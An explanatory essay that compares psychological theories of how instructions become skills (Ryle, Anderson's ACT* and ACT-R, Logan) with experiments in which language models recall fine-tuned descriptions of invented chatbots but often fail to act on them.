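# Limits of the human knowing-doing analogy for language models

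## Reciting a rule without following it

Language models can state a rule correctly and then fail to follow it. For example, a model trained on the sentence "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" may say "German" when asked which language Pangolin uses, but write in English when asked to reply as Pangolin to a question about the weather. Researchers who report such failures often compare them to a person who has learned from a book how to serve at tennis but still hits the ball into the net. Psychologists have detailed theories of how people turn this kind of knowledge into skill. Some parts of those theories may apply to language models and others may not.

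The Pangolin example comes from *Taken out of context* by Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), who invented seven chatbots and trained models on descriptions of them. A description here is a text that sets out how an agent behaves without giving an example of the behaviour. A demonstration would be a training example in which Pangolin replies in German. In the harder version of the test, one training text states that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin, another states that Pangolin answers in German, and the test question mentions only Latent AI. A model recalls the description if it produces it on request, and acts on it if it replies in German with no reminder.

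### How a model learns and answers

A language model is a program that computes which token, a word or part of a word, is likely to come next in a text. In next-token training, the model predicts each token of a very large body of text from the tokens before it, and after each prediction the training program adjusts the model slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use. Next-token training doesn't mark any sentence as an instruction, so the sentence about Pangolin is just more text to predict. The direct effect of training on it is to make "German" more likely after "The Pangolin chatbot answers in".

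Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller set of texts or tasks. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, and experimenters use it to insert facts that could not have been in any model's earlier training data, such as details about an invented chatbot. Many models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

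The context is the text a model can read while it answers: the user's question, any instructions, and whatever the model has written so far. The model can read a rule such as "answer in German" if it is in the prompt, but if the rule appeared only in training, any effect it has must come through the weights.

Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The written steps become part of the context, so a model that first writes "Latent AI makes Pangolin, and Pangolin answers in German" can then read facts that were stored in its weights. Berglund and colleagues did not allow chain of thought in their test.

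They wanted to measure out-of-context reasoning, the use of information seen in training but absent from the context to shape an answer. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, gives the example of a model that must immediately name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, without writing out intermediate steps. To answer Camilo José Cela, the model must combine her birth year, 1989, with the list of laureates, and the prompt contains neither. Evans's definition emphasizes the missing reasoning steps more than the missing information, and Evans notes that other definitions exist. In a 2023 talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans said a model might produce such an answer by retrieving the separate facts while it computes its reply, or because training had already merged them into a single stored fact.

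### Ryle's distinction and the psychologists' distinction

The philosophical side of the comparison goes back to Gilbert Ryle, who distinguished knowing that something is the case (that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela) from knowing how to do something (dance salsa). Ryle wanted to "prove that knowledge-how cannot be defined in terms of knowledge-that", as De Brigard quotes him in *Know-how, intellectualism, and memory systems* (2019). In Ryle's example of the clove hitch, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, a person who knows how to tie the knot shows it by tying it, but also by correcting mistakes, teaching pupils and working out what went wrong in a bad knot. Ryle also distinguished a pupil who answers multiplication problems by rote from one who calculates the answers, and was inclined to credit only the second with knowing how. His distinction therefore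 differs from the one between words and deeds, because some of the know-how he describes is verbal and a correct performance learned by rote may not count as know-how.

Ryle's opponents, the intellectualists, hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. According to Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, knowing how to dance salsa means knowing, in a suitably practical way, that a particular way of moving is a way to dance salsa. Much of the argument relies on cases. A master chef who loses both arms can no longer make an omelette but still seems to know how. A novice who lands a difficult somersault on a trampoline by luck was able to do it but did not know how. We can judge both cases without learning anything new about the brain.

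The Stanford entry traces the terms "declarative knowledge" and "procedural knowledge" to discussions of artificial intelligence, from which cognitive psychology adopted them. Declarative knowledge is knowledge that a person or system can state, such as a fact or a rule. Procedural knowledge is knowledge that they show by doing a task, whether or not they can state it. Usage varies, and the entry quotes a management paper by Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander that defines procedural knowledge as statements describing a process, which would be declarative under the definitions above.

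Memory researchers turned the distinction between declarative and procedural knowledge into a claim about how memory works. On the standard model, which De Brigard reviews, declarative memory depends on consciousness and is expressed in reports, procedural memory is expressed in performance, and the two rely on different brain systems. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire found that patients with amnesia learned to read mirror-reversed words although they were severely impaired at remembering new facts and events. They concluded that the distinction is reflected in the nervous system, and noted that it resembles Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. The two distinctions have since come to be treated as almost the same. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper on expertise, presents the psychologists' distinction as a recasting of Ryle's.

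Several philosophers later used the amnesia findings against the intellectualists. Their argument assumes first that knowing how amounts to procedural memory and knowing that to declarative memory, and second that the two kinds of memory are independent. De Brigard rejects both premises. Patients with amnesia do learn some new facts, and their skill learning is patchier than textbooks suggest. The first premise matters here because it can fail even if the brain keeps two separate stores. An intellectualist can answer that know-how is knowledge of a fact without being a declarative memory, and Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer have taken roughly this position. The Stanford entry adds that the two distinctions, between knowing how and knowing that and between procedural and declarative memory, line up only if all knowledge-that can be brought to consciousness, which some philosophers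 doubt.

The claim about memory and Ryle's claim should also be kept separate for models. If researchers found facts and skills in different weights, that would bear on the claim about memory but not on Ryle's. A sound argument for Ryle's claim would give no reason to expect a model trained on the Pangolin sentence to answer in English.

### What AI papers do with the comparison

Some papers use the comparison only as a label. A University of Washington doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Understanding Declarative and Procedural Knowledge in Language Models* (2026), uses "knowing that" for recalling facts and "knowing how" for performing tasks, without claiming anything about what produces either. Labels like these may be more or less useful, but they can hardly be false. Borrowing the distinction to design a system carries little more risk of being wrong. *TTSE* (2026) describes an AI agent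 with two banks of recorded experience, one for each kind of knowledge, and explicitly does not claim that models contain the same division. If the agent works well, that supports the design.

Other papers name a gap as if that explained it. In *Scaffolding the Strategist*, Singh (2026) gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, problems about firms that compete by choosing a location and a price. For three of the eight problems, a third model judged whether each answer identified the right principle and, separately, whether it carried the principle out. In 135 such judgments, GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle and carried it out correctly once. Singh calls this a declarative–procedural gap and mentions Ryle, but that doesn't establish its cause. A model that picks the right strategy and gets the equilibrium price wrong may be poor at the calculation.

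In Singh's tests, GPT-5-mini's scores fell by 0.63 points on a ten-point scale when the prompt told it to commit to an analytical framework before solving. Singh likens this to verbal overshadowing, in which putting something into words makes people worse at tasks that go better without words. Singh's own data count against the simplest version of this parallel. GPT-5-mini's scores rose by 0.31 in another condition that also made it state its principles first, so stating principles cannot by itself have caused the drop.

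Chen and Qu (2026) go furthest and derive predictions. *InvestPhilBench* tests whether models can reconstruct and apply the decision procedures of well-known investors. Warren Buffett's procedure has six gates in a fixed order, each with a criterion that can end the analysis. Buffett has said that drug companies lie outside what he understands, so a model applying his checklist to one should reject it at the first gate. A model that goes on to discuss the company's price-to-earnings ratio has failed, even if the discussion is sensible.

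The benchmark draws on psychologist John Anderson's 1983 theory that people first store instructions as facts and turn them into if-then rules through practice. Chen and Qu argue that text is a declarative medium, and that turning facts into procedures requires carrying them out, which models can't do when trained on text alone. They therefore predict that models will learn what each of Buffett's gates is about but miss the order of the gates and the criteria for stopping the analysis. They expect chain of thought to reduce this deficit but not eliminate it, and they identify training with feedback on each step as the way to eliminate it.

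The premise about text is the doubtful one. Training text contains demonstrations, such as worked sums, conversations and computer code, as well as descriptions. Predicting the next word of a German sentence is also a kind of practice at producing German, and a model that can answer in German owes much of that skill to it. Models that have gone through reinforcement learning have also trained on answers they produced themselves. Anderson's theory therefore gives no reason to expect a general deficit. It may still give reason to expect one wherever training supplied descriptions of a procedure but few demonstrations, which could be true of Buffett's checklist and is true of Pangolin by design.

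The evidence in *InvestPhilBench* is thin, and Chen and Qu call their comparison of models preliminary. In an early pilot, scores were 16 percentage points lower on questions that ask for an investor's whole framework than on questions about how the investor defines a concept. A later run with four newer models showed no such drop, and Chen and Qu now treat the earlier drop as an artifact of the pilot. They instead find the deficit in a stricter measure that scores each gate separately. On reconstructing frameworks, the best models score about 0.77 by this measure, while Claude's overall score is 0.93.

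But a lower score on a stricter test is weak evidence of a gap between knowing and doing. Reconstructing a framework mostly means listing its gates in order, which is still describing the framework rather than applying it. The gate-by-gate scores for applying a framework to a new scenario, 0.57 to 0.62, are closer to what Anderson's theory describes. Even these scores have another possible explanation, because a scenario adds length and more steps where a model can make mistakes. Nobody has given the test to people yet, so we don't know whether someone who had just read Buffett's letters would show the same pattern.

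### When a prediction carries over

Using the comparison to explain the gap between knowing and doing means claiming that the same kind of cause produces it in people and in models. The comparison can also be used to make predictions, on the claim that whatever widens or narrows the gap in people will do the same in models. Either claim could be wrong, but the predictions are easier to test, because many different causes could produce the same gap.

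A prediction holds if the same manipulation changes model behaviour in the same direction as human behaviour, and if the experimenter has ruled out simpler explanations. It fails if, under the same checks, the manipulation has no effect or the opposite effect. A general resemblance, such as beginners and models both making mistakes, is not enough, because unrelated systems make mistakes too. For example, if people come to follow an instruction without looking it up after carrying it out many times, then adding demonstrations to a model's training should raise its share of German replies more than adding the same amount of further description. Deciding what counts as the same manipulation takes some judgment. Fine-tuning on German replies written by someone else and rewarding the model for its own German replies could both count as practice, and they might give different results.

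A model's failure to reply in German may have a simpler explanation. The model may never have learned the sentence about Pangolin, which the experimenter can check by asking for it. It may write poor German, which will be clear if the prompt includes the instruction. Or it may have learned both facts without connecting Latent AI with Pangolin, in which case it should reply in German when the question names Pangolin. The experimenter should also give the test to a copy of the model without the fine-tuning, in case some German replies have nothing to do with the description. Where demonstrations do help, the model may only be continuing a familiar pattern because the test questions look like the training examples. Questions in a different form or setting are needed to tell whether it is following the rule.

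## How psychology explains the step from instruction to skill

To test whether predictions about people carry over to models, we first need a theory of human skill that makes predictions. Psychologists have traditionally started from three stages that Paul Fitts described in 1964. In the cognitive stage, a learner works from instructions, often repeating them aloud or silently, and makes many mistakes. In the associative stage, mistakes become rarer and the repeating stops. In the autonomous stage, performance keeps improving slowly, often with no clear end.

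Fitts described what an observer would see, and Anderson (1981), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, proposed processes that could produce it. Anderson published the theory as a journal article in 1982 and made it part of ACT*, a computer model of human thought, in 1983. Chen and Qu drew on the 1983 version for their benchmark of investors' methods, but Anderson later gave up an important part of that version.

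### Following an instruction from memory

In Anderson's theory, people hold knowledge in two forms. Facts, such as 4 + 8 = 12, sit in declarative memory and do nothing by themselves. Productions are if-then rules that fire when their condition matches the current situation. His examples include a general production for plurals (if the goal is to produce the plural of a noun, say the noun and add "s") and one for a single word (if the noun is "man", say "men"). When both match, the more specific one usually fires, provided the person has used it often enough to make it strong. In a later review, *Problem Solving and Learning* (1993), Anderson compared the production to the stimulus-response bond in older theories of learning.

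A new instruction enters memory as a fact. It can affect behaviour only because the learner already has general productions that read such facts and act on them. Anderson calls this use of facts interpretive, by analogy with a computer's interpreter, which runs a program by treating it as data.

Anderson's evidence came from students learning geometry. Their textbook listed four kinds of reason for a line in a proof: facts given in the problem, definitions, postulates (statements accepted without proof) and theorems. It didn't explain how to choose among them, but two students still had some success with the first exercise straight after reading the page. Anderson's simulation of an ideal student relied mostly on productions that weren't specific to geometry. One worked through a list of problems in order, another tried each method on a list, and another checked whether a statement appeared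 on a list. For the first line of the proof, the simulation tried the first reason in the textbook's list, found the line among the given facts and wrote "given".

The real students struggled where the book assumed a skill they lacked. Neither properly understood how to check that a rule implies a statement. One checked only whether the rule's conclusion matched the statement and ignored the rule's conditions. Copying worked examples had mixed results. One student adapted a proof about equal lengths to a problem about unequal ones by replacing the equals signs with "greater than" signs. This turned the line "ON = ON" into "BC > BC", and he then gave up on the example.

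In earlier work, Anderson had allowed people to turn an instruction directly into a production. He dropped the idea after critics objected that it made the learner too powerful to be human, and he came to think that such learning would also be dangerous. Suppose a gullible child hears, "If you want something then you can assume it has happened." A child who turned that sentence into a production would stop pursuing any goal, whereas a child who stored it as a fact would soon find that experience contradicted it and could mark it as false.

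The theory implies that, in this first phase, someone who remembers an instruction, understands it and has the general skills it calls for should be able to follow it at once, though slowly. People who use the theory to explain failures in models can easily miss this. The theory gives no reason to expect that a German speaker who knows that Pangolin answers in German, and who is asked to play Pangolin, would answer in English.

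### Knowledge compilation and tuning

Working from remembered instructions is slow because the learner has to retrieve each fact. It also fills working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep active at once. Anderson recorded a student using the side-angle-side postulate, which states that two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match. On the first problem, the student went back to the wording of the postulate, paused repeatedly, and matched one side or angle at a time. After four more problems, he picked out the postulate almost immediately, without reciting it.

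Anderson takes the change as a sign that the student no longer had to recall the postulate's wording. That may be right, but he was only one student, and he described his quick answer as a guess between two possibilities. The exercises since the first problem had used only two postulates.

Anderson explains the change by two processes, which he illustrates with dialling a telephone number. At first, one production dials the first digit and another dials whichever digit follows the one just dialled. Composition merges productions that fire in sequence, so that a single production dials the first two digits together. In general, from "IF A THEN B" and "IF C THEN D", composition produces

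IF A and (C − B) THEN B and D

where C − B stands for those conditions in C that action B does not already bring about. Composition saves steps, but the person must still hold the number in mind. Proceduralization removes that need by building the remembered fact into the production. If Mary's number is 432-2815, the result is a production that dials 4 and then 3 whenever the goal is to dial Mary's number. Further rounds of both processes lead to one production that dials all seven digits. Anderson reports that he knows some numbers in this way, as something to dial and not as a fact.

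Anderson calls the two processes together knowledge compilation and matches them to Fitts's associative stage. He also gives a reason for compilation to be gradual. A person still interpreting instructions can stop before pulling a lever and consider whether that would do any harm, but a compiled sequence leaves out many such checks. If compilation is slow, the learner is still partly working from the instructions when a missing check causes trouble, and can correct it. He connects this with the folk wisdom that people learning to fly make most of their errors at an intermediate level.

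Learning continues after the productions form, in what Anderson calls "tuning" and places in Fitts's autonomous stage. Generalization extracts what two productions have in common. For example, a child with one production for saying "my coat" and another for "my ball" can form a third that puts "my" before any object. Discrimination narrows a production that fires in too many situations. If a learner adds "s" to every present-tense verb, discrimination compares a case where this was right with one where it was wrong, and may add the condition that the subject is singular. Discrimination works only if the learner finds out about the error, either from someone else or by noticing a contradiction.

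Strengthening makes successful productions faster and more likely to fire. In Anderson's simulations, each use adds 0.025 to a production's strength unless something marks the use as an error. An error reduces the strength by a multiplicative factor of 0.25, which is usually a much bigger change. Anderson chose these values because they gave satisfactory results in simulations of language learning, and he doubted that the exact numbers mattered.

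### Landing a plane

Anderson had abandoned knowledge compilation by 1998, as Taatgen and Lee explain in *Production Compilation* (2003), because it had too little evidence behind it and gave his simulations too many chances to learn faulty productions. These made the simulations loop endlessly or stop too early. Composition could also keep merging productions into ever larger ones, until a computer could no longer match them to the situation in a reasonable time.

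ACT-R, the successor to ACT*, replaced the earlier mechanism with production compilation, which performs composition and proceduralization in a single step. It works within the constraint that a production can request at most one fact from declarative memory.

Taatgen and Lee show how this works in a simulated air traffic control task. Planes wait at three hold levels, and the player can land only those in Hold Level 1, which appears at the bottom left of the screen. A beginner has memorized two facts: that to land a plane one must attend to Hold Level 1, and where Hold Level 1 is. The beginner also has three general productions that would serve in any task:

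- If you have a task to do, ask memory for the next instruction.
- If the instruction is to attend to a place, ask memory where that place is.
- If memory has supplied a location, move your eyes to it.

Suppose the beginner has to land a plane. One production requests an instruction, and memory returns "attend to Hold Level 1". A second production then requests the location, and memory returns "bottom left". A third moves the eyes there. The beginner has had to wait for memory twice.

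Production compilation now merges the production that requests an instruction from memory with the one that requests a location. The merged production contains the instruction, so it no longer has to request it. The new rule is: if you have to land a plane, retrieve the location of Hold Level 1 from memory. This rule makes only one memory request, so it stays within the limit. The next time the player lands a plane, this production fires just before the one that moves the eyes. Production compilation then merges these two, which builds in the location as well. The result is a production specific to the task: if you have to land a plane, move your eyes to the bottom left of the screen.

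The player no longer needs to retrieve either fact, and the finished production doesn't include Hold Level 1. If the designers moved Hold Level 1 to the top right, the production would still send the player's eyes to the bottom left. But the player still has the general productions and could use them to retrieve the new location.

Adding three numbers shows how narrow such productions can be. A person retrieves the sum of the first two, then the sum of that result and the third, and then answers. The older mechanism could have merged these steps into one production that adds any three numbers in a single step, which people generally can't do even after a lot of practice. Under the one-retrieval limit, merging two steps builds the retrieved sum into the new production. Someone who adds 1, 2 and 3 can therefore learn a production that answers 6, but only for those numbers. Taatgen and Lee suggest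 that people probably do learn this sum, but probably don't learn the sum of 9, 3 and 4, because it seldom comes up.

A compiled production is narrow only with respect to the fact built into it. *Why do children learn to say “Broke”?* (Taatgen and Anderson, 2002) simulates a child who sometimes forms a past tense by analogy, recalling a pair such as "work" and "worked" and copying the ending. Merging these steps builds in the ending "-ed" but not a particular verb, so the new production applies to every verb, including "break". It starts with a lower estimated value than the productions it came from, and the simulation comes to rely on it only if it works better than they do.

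Taatgen and Lee compared their simulation with records of 65 college students over ten 10-minute sessions of the air traffic task. The number of planes landed rose in much the same way for both (r² = 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The simulation did better than the students at first because it started with complete instructions and the location of everything on the screen. Two curves that climb and then level off will correlate highly whatever produces them, so the close fit shows only that production compilation could account for the students' improvement.

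Papers on language models that cite the 1983 theory therefore cite a mechanism that its author has given up. This weakens Chen and Qu's argument only a little, because in ACT-R people still store instructions as facts and build productions by using them. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* cites Anderson's work from 1982 and 2020 for this outline and extends it to how people learn to control their own attention and emotions. An argument that depends on practice producing one large, general routine is weakened more, because the new mechanism rules out many of the mergers that would create it.

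### Remembered cases

Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, explained the effects of practice without any new productions. Children first add small numbers by counting and later simply remember the answers. Logan proposed that other skills become automatic in the same way. The learner begins with an algorithm, a general method good enough for the task. Each time the learner attends to a problem, memory stores that occasion separately, and attending to the same problem again retrieves the earlier ones. The algorithm and memory retrieval run at the same time, and the learner can respond with whichever answer arrives first.

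The learner can speed up even if the algorithm doesn't. As memories of past occasions accumulate, the fastest of them tends to be retrieved sooner, just as the fastest of thirty runners will usually beat the fastest of three. Logan simulated this race between the algorithm and the memories, using various speeds for each. On average, the algorithm finished first 21% of the time after an item had appeared 16 times, and 16% of the time after 32 appearances. Each extra occasion helps less than the one before, which produces the regular practice curve that psychologists find in most skills.

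If Logan is right, practice should help very little with new problems. Someone who has memorized 3 + 4 has no answer to retrieve for 3 + 5 and must go back to counting, whereas a production for adding could apply to both. Production compilation weakens this contrast, because a production that answers 6 to 1 + 2 + 3 applies to no more problems than a remembered case does. The theories still differ over whether the knowledge can be used in reverse. A production leads only from its condition to its action, but a person who remembers that D plus three letters is G can also use that memory to work back from G to D.

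### Rules learned from examples

Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, used direction to compare the two kinds of theory. In the account Anderson then favoured, learners start by copying examples and gradually form productions. In Logan's, they start with a general method and gradually collect examples.

Participants memorized eight facts about sports, such as that skydiving took place on Saturday at 5 and on Monday at 4. The experimenters did not mention at first that each fact illustrated a rule. The second skydiving session always came two days later and one hour earlier, so a participant who saw Friday at 3 should answer Sunday at 2. In three experiments lasting four or five days, participants practised most of the rules in one direction before encountering them in the other.

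Early on, participants were no better in the direction they had practised. Anderson and colleagues infer that they had put the rule into words, since a statement such as "two days later and one hour earlier" works equally well both ways. In the first experiment, some participants were asked about their method and said they were using rules for most problems, even on the first day. After about 50 uses of a rule, participants did better in the practised direction, which is the sign of a production. On the last day of the second experiment, answers took 6.40 seconds in the practised direction and 6.72 seconds in reverse.

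Participants in that experiment were also faster on problems they had met many times than on new ones (6.33 versus 6.80 seconds), as Logan's theory predicts. Both differences are small but statistically reliable. By the end, participants could not recall 37% of the examples they had started from, yet made errors on only 3% of the practice problems. They could apply many of the rules without being able to recall the examples that taught them, which is the reverse of the failure researchers report in models.

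The third experiment varied the problems people practised on. One group saw only two problems for each rule, over and over. When everyone then received new problems, this group took 11.19 seconds on average, compared with 9.58 for those who had practised only on new problems and 9.00 for those who had practised on a mixture.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that both accounts are partly right. They describe four overlapping ways to answer a problem: by analogy with a studied example, by a rule put into words, by a production, and by remembering the answer to the same problem. Because people move gradually from one to another and use several at once, Anderson and colleagues think it implausible that a single mechanism explains skill. Unusually, their participants memorized examples before they knew there was anything to learn from them. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about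 people who begin with a written rule, the closer parallel to a model trained on a description.

### The Einstellung effect

Practice can also make people worse at finding a good solution. In the 1940s and 1950s, Abraham Luchins studied the Einstellung effect, in which people keep using a method that has worked before when a better one is available. In one version, people solved a series of geometry problems by proving that two triangles were congruent. The next problem looked similar but had a much shorter solution, because the two angles were opposite each other where two lines crossed and so had to be equal. People who had worked through the series tended to prove the triangles congruent anyway, while people who had not were much more likely to find the short proof.

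Anderson explains the effect by composition. Before the series, the production for opposite angles has a more specific condition than the one that begins a triangle proof, so it takes precedence when both match. During the series, composition merges the steps of the triangle proof into one production with a long list of conditions. Neither production is then a more specific version of the other, so the choice depends on strength. Recent practice has made the triangle production stronger, so it can fire first and prevent the short proof.

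Anderson regards this as an occasional drawback of a useful habit, since a sequence of steps that has worked recently will probably work again. Experts do this too. He describes a problem that he and his colleagues solved in the same roundabout way as their student, using a theorem that the textbook had just introduced. The teacher's edition gave a much simpler proof.

The effect can appear after about six problems, whereas the experiments Anderson cites on fully automatic responses needed hundreds of trials. He inferred that composition works faster than proceduralization. Production compilation combines the two in one step, so under that account the gap would need a different explanation. ACT-R also chooses among productions differently, by estimating from experience how likely each is to succeed and how long it will take. It could still choose a routine with a good record over a shorter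 method that the person has hardly tried. The effect is therefore a safer basis for predictions about models than Anderson's original explanation of it.

### Predictions to test on models

The theories disagree about what practice stores, but between them they suggest six predictions that experimenters can test on language models.

1. **A learner can follow an understood instruction immediately, if slowly.** A model that has learned the Pangolin sentence should answer in German if it has a chance to retrieve the sentence first, for example by writing it in its chain of thought. The prediction has exceptions even in people, who sometimes ignore a requirement they can still state, a failure that psychologists call goal neglect.

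2. **Use builds skill, and rereading doesn't.** Production compilation merges only productions that have fired. Reading an instruction again may make it easier to remember, but it creates no production for carrying it out. This is why demonstrations should do more for the Pangolin model than further description.

3. **Gains follow a regular curve, large at first and then smaller.** Anderson and Logan both predict this, so finding the curve in a model wouldn't decide between them.

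4. **Skill transfers poorly to a different use.** People who practised a rule in one direction were slower in the other. In the same way, training a model to reply in German as Pangolin should do less for its ability to name Pangolin when it sees a German reply and has to say which chatbot wrote it.

5. **Verbal rehearsal drops out.** Early in training, a model may follow a rule only if it writes the rule down first. After enough practice it should do as well when the experimenter allows it to write nothing but the answer. A shorter chain of thought would not be enough to confirm this, because training can reward short answers directly.

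6. **Compiled routines persist when the instruction changes.** This goes a step beyond Luchins, who changed the problem and not the instruction. If a model has practised replying in German as Pangolin and the prompt then states that Pangolin now answers in French, some replies should still come out in German, and more practice should make such replies more common.

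## What models do after training on a written description

The first prediction was that a model, like a person, can follow an instruction it has learned if it has a chance to retrieve it. Berglund and colleagues used a harder test that allowed no chain of thought. Most later work on the question starts from their findings.

### Seven invented chatbots

Each of the seven chatbots had a one-sentence description of its task. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3-175B, an OpenAI model from 2020, on 300 copies of each description. They used the base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They then gave the model 100 inputs per chatbot, each in a prompt that named the chatbot and left space for its reply. For Pangolin, any reply in German counted as correct.

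GPT-3 averaged 2% before this training and at most 6% after it. It did worse after five passes through the data than after one, although those five passes included the Pangolin sentence 1,500 times. Berglund and colleagues doubt that the rise to 6% was real, because the automatic grading of one task was unreliable.

They then had ChatGPT write 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and checked by hand that none contained an example of the task. GPT-3-175B scored 17% after training on these. In the harder, two-document version, the best score was 9%, from LLaMA-13B, a much smaller model made by Meta.

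The models were far better at recalling the descriptions than at acting on them. Berglund and colleagues asked about each chatbot's task in wordings not used in training, and marked an answer correct if it contained the right keyword. With enough paraphrases, even the smallest models became almost perfect at this. They improved much less at acting on what they recalled, and larger models did better.

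### What paraphrases and demonstrations each added

Berglund and colleagues also tried adding demonstrations, though never of the seven tasks in the test. They invented three more chatbots and included descriptions and 50 demonstrations of each. In one demonstration, a chatbot called Oryx writes the thought that it is Oryx and so must respond in French, then replies in French. They hoped the model would learn from such cases that descriptions predict behaviour, and apply this to chatbots it had only read about.

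Demonstrations without paraphrases had no measurable effect. Paraphrases gave a score of 17% without demonstrations and 37% with them. With demonstrations included, replacing only a tenth of the repeated sentences with paraphrases was enough to bring the score clearly above the untrained model's 2%.

Berglund and colleagues left open why paraphrases help. One possible reason is that a model can predict 300 identical sentences by memorizing one string of words, whereas training on varied sentences rewards it for connecting "Pangolin" with "German" however they are phrased. Word order may matter too, since models trained on a statement in one direction often can't complete it in the other (the reversal curse). Mixing the chatbot descriptions with ordinary web text lowered scores only modestly, even when the web text made up 80% of the data.

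The average of 37% hides large differences between tasks:

| Chatbot | Task | GPT-3-175B, with paraphrases and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Reply "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% |
| Raccoon | Give the opposite of an adjective | 70% |
| Aardvark | Give a country's international calling code | 60% |
| Kakapo | Pick out the name in a text | 10% |
| Narwhal | Say whether a text is positive or negative | 10% |
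| Pangolin | Reply in German | 0% |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% |

Quokka's perfect score is the least informative because the description contains the exact sentence Quokka has to say, so a model can pass by reciting part of what it memorized. A perfect score on Quokka and zero on the other six tasks would average 14%, so the 17% from paraphrases alone may reflect very little ability to act on the other descriptions.

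Pangolin, the example that papers usually quote, scored zero, but this result depended on the prompt. In the version of the test that required two documents and used a differently worded prompt, GPT-3 models answered most of the questions in German. They almost certainly used the descriptions to do this, since the prompt didn't mention German or Pangolin.

### A missing trigger

To reply as Pangolin, a model has to remember the description and be able to write German. It also needs a trigger, something that makes it use the description when it gets a prompt about Pangolin. The recall test shows that the models remembered the descriptions, and Berglund and colleagues point out that GPT-3-175B was already familiar with tasks like replying in German from its original training. So the trigger is the part most likely to be missing.

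A further comparison supports this. Berglund and colleagues put the instruction itself in the prompt ("Answer the question in German"), after a few examples of a model following unrelated instructions. Models of every size did better this way than when the description was only in their weights. From the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to the 175-billion one, the advantage of having the instruction in the prompt grew. (Parameters are another name for weights, and their number is the usual measure of a model's size.)

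GPT-3 can already write German, and a reminder in the prompt is enough to make it do so. Someone learning to serve at tennis knows when to serve but still has to practise the movement, which rereading the instructions can't replace. Comparing GPT-3 to the tennis novice is therefore misleading, because the model needs a reminder to use a skill it already has, while the novice has yet to learn the skill.

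The result also doesn't fit well with Anderson's account of early skill, since GPT-3 answered immediately but incorrectly, while beginners in that account are slow but accurate. If the comparison with people holds at all, the model lacked the general habit of consulting remembered instructions, which Anderson assumes every learner already has. Knowledge compilation comes later, so it doesn't explain the failure.

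Some failures had causes other than a missing trigger. The smaller models did worse even when the instruction was in the prompt, so some of their errors must come from being bad at the tasks. A model can also correctly identify Aardvark's task as giving calling codes but be unable to give the code for Zimbabwe.

The first prediction concerns a model that has had a chance to retrieve the rule, so GPT-3's immediate answers don't settle it. Berglund and colleagues also tried a prompt that invites the model to write a thought before replying, in the same format as the demonstrations. GPT-3 scored 42% with this prompt and 37% with the standard one, and they found no significant advantage for prompts of this kind overall. These averages don't show whether the model wrote down the wrong rule or wrote down the right one and didn't follow it. GPT-3 also predates the training that makes current models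 good at working through a problem in writing, so this is only weak evidence against the prediction.

### Whether the name only cues words

The successes may come from word association. After training on hundreds of sentences that mention both Aardvark and calling codes, the model may simply be more likely to produce the words "calling code" when it sees the name. If its reply begins "The calling code for Australia is", it can finish the sentence from ordinary knowledge. The opening words would then have prompted the right answer without the model treating the description as a rule. The original scoring couldn't rule this out, because it accepted any reply that contained the right number. Berglund and colleagues looked through ten replies per task for recited descriptions and found none, but a lead-in like this one is easy to miss.

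A follow-up experiment with davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3, counted only replies that gave the answer straight away. This halved the average score, from 34% to 17%, but adding a few examples of the expected format to the prompt recovered most of the loss. So for at least some of the longer replies, the model could have answered directly but needed examples to show that a direct answer was expected.

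The same follow-up added more inventive paraphrases, including poems and mock reports. The score for calling codes rose by about 70 percentage points and the score for German rose from zero to 20%, but several other tasks didn't benefit. The follow-up also tested tasks that are less common in ordinary text. The model improved at naming the month of a holiday and at replying with a much larger number than the one in the prompt, but most of the other new tasks showed no real gain. Scores varied widely with prompt wording, from 32% to 50% in one comparison, so small differences in any of these experiments mean little.

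German is a better test of the cueing explanation than calling codes. "German" is an English word, so making it more likely doesn't produce a German sentence. If the reply starts in German, the model must have got from the language's name to the language without first writing a reminder. GPT-3-175B did this on most questions with one prompt and never with another, which suggests that the connection existed but was fragile.

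### Descriptions that go against demonstrations

In the chatbot experiments, nothing in the training data suggested answering in a language other than German. In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) studied what happens when descriptions conflict with demonstrations. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat, a small assistant model from Meta, on conversations in which the assistant gives advice about broken objects but refuses to give any about injured body parts. The training data also contained statements that chatbots should always answer questions about certain body parts, such as toes, that never came up in the conversations. They then tested whether the model would answer a question about a toe.

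The assistant in these conversations always began with "Sure" when it helped and "Sorry" when it refused. Meinke and Evans therefore compared the probabilities of those two words at the very start of the reply, in a model trained with the statements and in one trained without them:

effect = log (p(Sure) / p(Sorry)) with statements − log (p(Sure) / p(Sorry)) without statements

The sign was reversed for statements that tell the model to refuse, so a positive effect always means the model moved in the direction of the statement. The average effect over 20 training runs was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.94).

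An effect of 0.58 multiplies the odds of "Sure" by about 1.8. Meinke and Evans compare this to the chance of helping rising from 1% to 3%, but their own formula gives 1.8%. Either way, the model would still refuse nearly every time. If a person had watched the same conversations and then read that questions about toes should always get an answer, they would probably treat toes as an exception.

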